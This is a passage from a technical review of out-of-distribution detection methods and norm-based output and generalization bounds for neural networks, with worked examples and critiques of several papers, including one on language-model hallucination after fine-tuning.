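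*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits each feature vector into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and an orthogonal residual. Training images of the same class tend to have residuals that point in a similar direction, and about 13 images per ImageNet class are enough to estimate it. The residuals of unfamiliar images match that direction less well. Adding this similarity to the energy score gave the highest average AUC of the methods compared, 84.9% over five combinations of network and training set. Energy alone averaged 80.6%, and the best competitor averaged 83.6%.

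The paper argues that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. But perpendicular vectors can still be statistically dependent, and the measured correlation was 0.30 to 0.40. The energy score also uses the residual. For example, suppose the weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the features are $(1,0.3)$. The predicted class is "cat", and the residual, $(0,0.3)$, adds 0.24 to the score for "dog".

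The performance of other feature-based methods depends heavily on the architecture. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features had an AUC of 80.8% with one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, but 44.8%, worse than guessing, with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The paper attributes the poor result to a common problem in high dimensions, where a few training points become the nearest neighbours of almost every input.

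The same method can differ in how well it detects unfamiliar images, even between networks with similar accuracy on the same classes. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one pretrained on a large general dataset and the other trained on CIFAR-100 alone. The nearest-neighbour score had an average AUC of 92.2% for the pretrained network and 83.9% for the other, while the energy score changed little, from 85.5% to 84.3%. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, fell from 81.3% to 21.0%, which means that on the second network it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than ordinary ones.

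GradPCA uses gradients instead of features. For each input, it calculates how the output would change with each weight, then measures how much of that gradient lies in the subspace spanned by the average gradients of the training classes. Its average AUC on the pretrained network was 94.0%, slightly below the 95.4% of a feature-based method. Seleznova and colleagues prefer gradients because they have many more dimensions, which should make it harder for an OOD input to match the training subspace. They also warn that the features of OOD inputs can stay in the training subspace, and that adversarial inputs can produce hidden-layer features that resemble those of training data.

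### Unfamiliar questions in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a later paper by Kang and other colleagues, examines how language models answer questions that go beyond what they learned before fine-tuning (further training on example answers). When a model invents an answer to such a question, the answer tends to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", changes how the model answers unfamiliar questions afterwards.

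This resembles reversion to the OCS, but the constant is different. Suppose 10% of the fine-tuning questions are unfamiliar and all have the answer "I don't know", while the familiar questions have other answers. The OCS for the whole dataset gives "I don't know" a probability of 10%. A model that follows the unfamiliar examples would give this answer far more often to new unfamiliar questions.

The model may learn to recognise unfamiliar questions and treat them as a separate category. Another possible explanation is closer to Kang and colleagues' account of image networks. If unfamiliar questions already produce weak features during fine-tuning, the training answers to those questions would largely determine the biases, because the model can fit the familiar questions through the signal from their features. The model's outputs alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, which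 would require measuring feature norms and singular directions, as was done on MNIST and CIFAR10.

The same paper finds that reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, also hallucinate on unfamiliar material and can undermine training for factual accuracy. Controlling the direction of the reward models' errors made generated biographies and book and film plots more accurate. Developers can therefore choose the fallback answer, at least for the kinds of unfamiliar question that appear in fine-tuning.

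### From the tested shifts to a new one

All these experiments measure how networks behave on shifts that researchers chose. The error bars in Kang and colleagues' plots come from five training runs, so they show how much the result varies with the randomness of training, but not how much it would vary over other shifts. The main comparison has nine pairings of a dataset with a type of shift. Even if nine shifts drawn at random from all those a network might meet had all shown reversion to the OCS, up to 28% of shifts could still be exceptions at 95% confidence. The actual shifts were not a random sample, and changing the corruption on the face images was enough to reverse the result.

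More experiments would not remove the need for an assumption. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which shifted distributions matter. For example, if a detector accepts 95% of training inputs and the shifted distribution consists only of inputs it accepts, it flags none of the shifted inputs, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of them.

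A guarantee for a single input is possible under stronger conditions. Seleznova and colleagues assume that the covariance matrix of the chosen features or gradients has low rank $C$ on the training distribution, and that the estimated matrix differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in spectral norm. Let $\lambda_C$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true matrix. If the share of an input's squared feature length inside the estimated subspace is less than

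$$1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C-\epsilon},$$

the input lies outside the support of the training distribution. With $\epsilon=0.1\lambda_C$, the threshold is 78%. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, it is zero and the test can never certify anything. The exact low rank is also essential, because a little variation in every direction gives the true covariance full rank.

The test can certify that an input is OOD, but an input that passes may still be OOD. The certificate also concerns only the input's origin, not the network's output. An input can have half its squared feature length outside the training subspace and still have a large component along the dominant direction. The output may then be large, and it may be right or wrong.

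## Computed values of norm-based bounds on real networks

The bounds on a network's output that are computed from its weights all contain the product of the layers' spectral norms. Whether they are useful depends on how large that product is after training. Much of the evidence about its size comes from research on ordinary test error, where several well-known bounds contain the same product.

### How quickly the product grows

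For a 20-layer network, the product of the spectral norms is $1.5^{20}\approx3{,}325$ if each layer has norm 1.5 and 6.7 if each has norm 1.1, whatever the data. The network stretches an input by the full product only if the features entering each layer lie along that layer's dominant direction and ReLU removes nothing. If each layer stretches its input by 80% of its maximum, the whole network stretches the input by only 1.2% of the product.

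The gap is large even before training. A common initialisation draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the layer's width, which keeps the mean squared length of the features constant across layers. But a wide square matrix drawn this way has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the trivial bound for 20 layers is about a billion times the input's length.

For inputs of length up to $R$ and a smallest training margin of $q_{\min}$, the constant $C_0$ from Theorem 4.1 becomes

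$$C_0=\frac{R\,\prod_i\|W_i\|}{q_{\min}}.$$

With $R=1$, $q_{\min}=10$ and 20 layers of norm 1.5, $C_0$ is 333. The printed version of Theorem 4.1 is never tighter than the trivial bound. For this $C_0$, the repaired version guarantees that shifted outputs stay below the smallest training margin only if $\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1$ is under 0.000009, so even a matrix of exactly rank one would need $\varepsilon<0.003$.

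### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured these products in fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 trained on MNIST. They trained on one example at a time and stopped when 99% of the digits had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

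They evaluated two bounds on ordinary test error, from work by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues. For $N$ training examples, depth $L$, width $m$, margin $\gamma$ and initial weights $Z_i$, the second has the form

$$\frac{R\,L\sqrt m}{\gamma\sqrt N}\;\prod_i\|W_i\|\;\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\|W_i-Z_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. As $N$ increased, the test error fell as $N^{-0.43}$, but both bounds rose at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by 63% and made the bounds nearly five times larger.

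Most of this growth came from the product of spectral norms, which grew in proportion to $N$. The distance from the initial weights grew roughly as $N^{0.4}$. If the spectral norms of all five layers grow at the same rate, each grows as $N^{0.2}$, and so does the square root in the formula. Multiplying that square root by the product of spectral norms and by $1/\sqrt N$ gives $N^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate.

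The effect is worse for shifted inputs. Because the input length and the target margin stayed fixed, $C_0$ also grew roughly in proportion to $N$, so ten times the data made the limit of $1/C_0^2$ on $\varepsilon^2+r_j^2-1$ about 100 times stricter. The growth was strongest in the first layer, which acts directly on the shifted input.

The result depends on the training settings.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
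|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1 | $N^{0.68}$ | $N^{-0.43}$ |
| Batch size 32 | $N^{-0.23}$ | $N^{-0.44}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | $N^{-0.07}$ | $N^{-0.35}$ |

With the number of examples fixed at 16,384, larger batches shrank the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly. With squared loss, which does not push the weights to infinity, the product still grew roughly as $N^{0.3}$.

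### A classifier with memorised noise, and a reply

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method used to prove these bounds. This method bounds the gap between true error and sample error for every classifier that training might return, on all typical samples at once. They construct a linear example in which the method must fail.

Each input with label $y$ has a signal part $2yu$, with $\|u\|=1/\sqrt N$, and a Gaussian noise part in $D$ dimensions with squared length close to 32. Training from zero gives signal weights $2Nu$ and noise weights equal to the sum of the training noise vectors multiplied by their labels. On a new example, the signal contributes a margin of 4, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{N/D}$. If $D=1{,}000N$, the standard deviation is about 1 and the error is 0.004%.

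On a training example, the memorised noise raises the margin to about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example lowers it to about $-28$, so the classifier misclassifies them all. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is just as probable as the original, and a two-sided uniform bound has to allow for its gap of nearly 100%.

The reversed sample is also a shifted dataset. Its inputs have the same lengths and signal as the training inputs and differ only in the direction of the residual.

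A ReLU network behaved the same way. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had 100,000 hidden neurons. Its test error fell as $N^{-0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of training points. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point by 0.1 onto the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points.

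Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) reply that uniform convergence can still help if one applies it to a surrogate predictor. They bound the surrogate's error, then relate the learned predictor's error to it. They use this method to bound the error of a classifier that interpolates its training data, even though no fixed class containing that classifier has a tight two-sided uniform bound.

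In the linear example, the natural surrogate keeps the signal weights and drops the noise weights. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The surrogate approach adds the missing comparison between the two classifiers, but in this example the comparison assumes that new noise is independent of the training noise. The reversed sample violates that assumption, so the approach can give a guarantee for ordinary test error but not for error under shift.

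Nagarajan and Kolter also say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence working with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their survey of earlier bounds lists some that are non-vacuous on MNIST and even ImageNet, but these apply to randomised or compressed versions of the trained network.

### Which measures track the loss of accuracy under shift

A bound can be far too large and still be useful for ranking networks. A bound that was always 1,000 times the true error would put them in the right order. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested how well about 40 measures rank networks, including the product of spectral norms.

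They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed. They computed each measure using only ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The target was the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on clean test images, on corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) or on sequences of perturbed images (CIFAR-10-P).

The score is the Kendall rank correlation averaged over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. It is 1 if a larger measure always goes with a larger gap, and 0 if there is no relation. The table gives the score averaged over the three architectures.

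| Measure | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

A score of −0.08 means that, ignoring ties, the network with the larger product had the larger gap in 46% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, a larger product tended to go with a larger gap on clean images (0.29) but a smaller gap on corrupted images (−0.18), so results on clean data can be misleading.

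Sharpness measures how much the loss rises after a small step in the weights, and the input-gradient norm measures how fast the loss changes with the input. The product of norms bounds the worst-case sensitivity to the input over the whole input space. In this benchmark, the input-gradient norm at the training images predicted performance under corruption better than the product of norms did, but it did not predict the clean gap.

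For other measures, the correlation depended on the architecture. On corrupted images, calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, had an average correlation of 0.36 for the Network in Network architecture and 0.04 for a three-layer network. Most correlations were also weaker when the target was the drop in accuracy from the clean to the shifted test set.

The product in this benchmark differs from the trivial bound. Nakai and colleagues flatten each convolution kernel into a matrix before computing its norm. The full convolution applies the kernel at overlapping positions, so for a 3-by-3 kernel its norm can be up to three times that of the flattened matrix. The product also leaves out the residual network's skip connections and normalisation.

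A second test used each measure to pick one network from a set. The score was 0 for picking the network with the smallest shifted gap and 1 for picking the one with the largest. Over 26 sets, a version of sharpness scaled by the distance from the initial weights scored 0.13, the input-gradient norm 0.14, clean validation accuracy 0.18 and a random choice 0.39. The intervals for the first three overlap widely, so the sharpness and gradient measures may add little to an ordinary validation set.

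The main version of this test included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, which limits the training error to 1.4%. A small gap therefore means high accuracy on shifted images, whereas without this limit it could just mean poor training accuracy. Nakai and colleagues did not specify the threshold in advance, and their evidence covers only synthetic changes to small images.

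### A bound from the geometry of the test set

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, report agreement between a bound and the true test error to within 22% on average. The bound makes no assumption about the test distribution, so it would also cover shifted data. For a network that fits its training data $(x_i,y_i)$ exactly, the mean squared error on $n$ test examples $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$ satisfies

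$$\mathcal E_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\frac{C^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\min_i\Big(\|W_1(\tilde x_j-x_i)\|+\|\tilde y_j-y_i\|\Big)^2,$$

where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first, or 1 if that is larger. The proof is the triangle inequality. The network is exactly right at $x_i$, its output changes by at most $C\|W_1(\tilde x_j-x_i)\|$ on the way to $\tilde x_j$, and the last term covers any difference between the labels. Computing the bound requires the test labels, which would also give the test error directly.

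The 22% figure is for a network that Bapu and colleagues constructed by hand, for the case where there are no more training examples than input dimensions. Its first layer is the minimum-norm linear regression from images to labels, and every later layer copies the result. Extra layers change nothing, so the bound does not depend on the architecture.

For this network, the bound almost has to agree with the true error, because both come from the same linear regression. The first layer maps every training image of a digit exactly to that digit's label vector, so the minimum in the formula occurs at a training image with the same label as the test image. The whole bound then reduces to the regression's test error before ReLU. The true error is the regression's test error after ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which accounts for the 22% difference.

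The experiment used a bias-free network with one hidden layer of 784 neurons, trained on MNIST and tested on 20 fixed images. The table gives the bound divided by the test error for training sets of 20 to 200 images. The computation used the product of the spectral norms of the layers after the first in place of the Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
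| Trained from random weights | 29.21 | 34.51 | 48.09 |

A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1 on these labels. At a ratio of 34.51, the bound for the trained network is below 1 only if its test error is under 0.029, which is very unlikely with at most 200 training images. By comparison, Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement bound, computed from the logits of deep networks with ordinary training, came within 15 percentage points of true accuracy on average.

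Zero training loss does not generally confine the first layer to the span of the training inputs, although Theorem 1.3 in the paper also states that it does. The constructed network's first layer is confined to that span, but Melamed and colleagues showed that training from random weights leaves components outside the span in place. These components can increase both the bound and the error on inputs outside the span.

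### Biases, skip connections and normalisation

Theorem 4.1 covers bias-free, fully connected networks. Most networks in practice have at least one feature that breaks its argument.

Biases add a part to the output that does not depend on the input. Working through the layers as Bapu and colleagues do in their appendix gives

$$|f(x)|\;\le\;\|x\|\prod_i\|W_i\|+\sum_i\|b_i\|\prod_{k>i}\|W_k\|.$$

With 20 layers of norm 1.5 and biases of length 0.1, the second term is 665, even if the shifted input has no component along any dominant direction.

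A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $h+W_2\sigma(W_1h)$. If $h$ is perpendicular to the dominant direction of $W_1$, the second term may be small, but $h$ passes through at full length. For the same reason, a low-rank weight matrix does not make the block low-rank. For example, adding a rank-one matrix of norm 1 along one direction to the $100\times100$ identity gives one singular value of 2 and 99 of 1, so the norm ratio is 5.1.

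Layer normalisation can undo the shrinkage that the theorem relies on. If a shifted input's features are a tenth of the usual length but point in the same direction, normalisation restores their length. It also makes the product of norms uninformative about the weights before it, because multiplying those weights by 10 multiplies the product by 10 but leaves the output unchanged.

Batch normalisation uses fixed training statistics at inference, so one can fold it into the neighbouring weight matrix and compute norms as usual. But the folded matrix can have a large norm. If a neuron's input had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training, normalisation multiplies its weights by 100, and a shift that increases that input's variation has a large effect.

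### How to evaluate the dominant-direction bound

Kang and colleagues measured feature norms and alignment shares, but computing the bound also requires the component along a single direction, the spectral norms and the norm ratios.

A fair test would start with a bias-free, fully connected network with one output, trained on two classes. For each layer it would report the spectral norm, the norm ratio $r_j$ and the second-largest singular value $\tau_j$. For each shifted dataset it would report $\varepsilon$, the root mean square of $u_j\cdot h$, where $h$ is the feature vector entering layer $j$. If $h_\perp$ is the rest of $h$, the bound is

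$$\mathbb E|f(x)|\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{i>j}\|W_i\|\Big)\sqrt{\|W_j\|^2\,\mathbb E(u_j\cdot h)^2+\tau_j^2\,\mathbb E\|h_\perp\|^2}.$$

The first layer is the most informative choice, because there $h$ is the input itself.

The report should compare this value with the trivial bound, the smallest training margin and the observed mean of $|f(x)|$ on both shifted and held-out training data. For example, suppose four layers have spectral norms 3, 2, 2 and 1.5, the smallest margin is 2, all inputs have length 1, $\tau_1=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound is then 9.1, and the trivial bound is 18. If the observed mean is 0.4, the bound holds and is about half the trivial bound, but it is about 23 times the observed mean and well above the margin. It would fall below the margin only if $\tau_1$ were under 0.15, which is 5% of the largest singular value.

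The evaluation should cover several random seeds, because the dominant direction can change from seed to seed. It should also vary the initial weights and weight decay, which control the residual. The shifts should include adversarial inputs and a corruption like the impulse noise that lengthened the feature vectors of face images. On those shifts, a correct bound has to rise with the output. If the bound is equally large on every dataset, $\varepsilon$ has no practical effect on it, and the bound cannot explain why outputs shrink on some shifts and grow on others.
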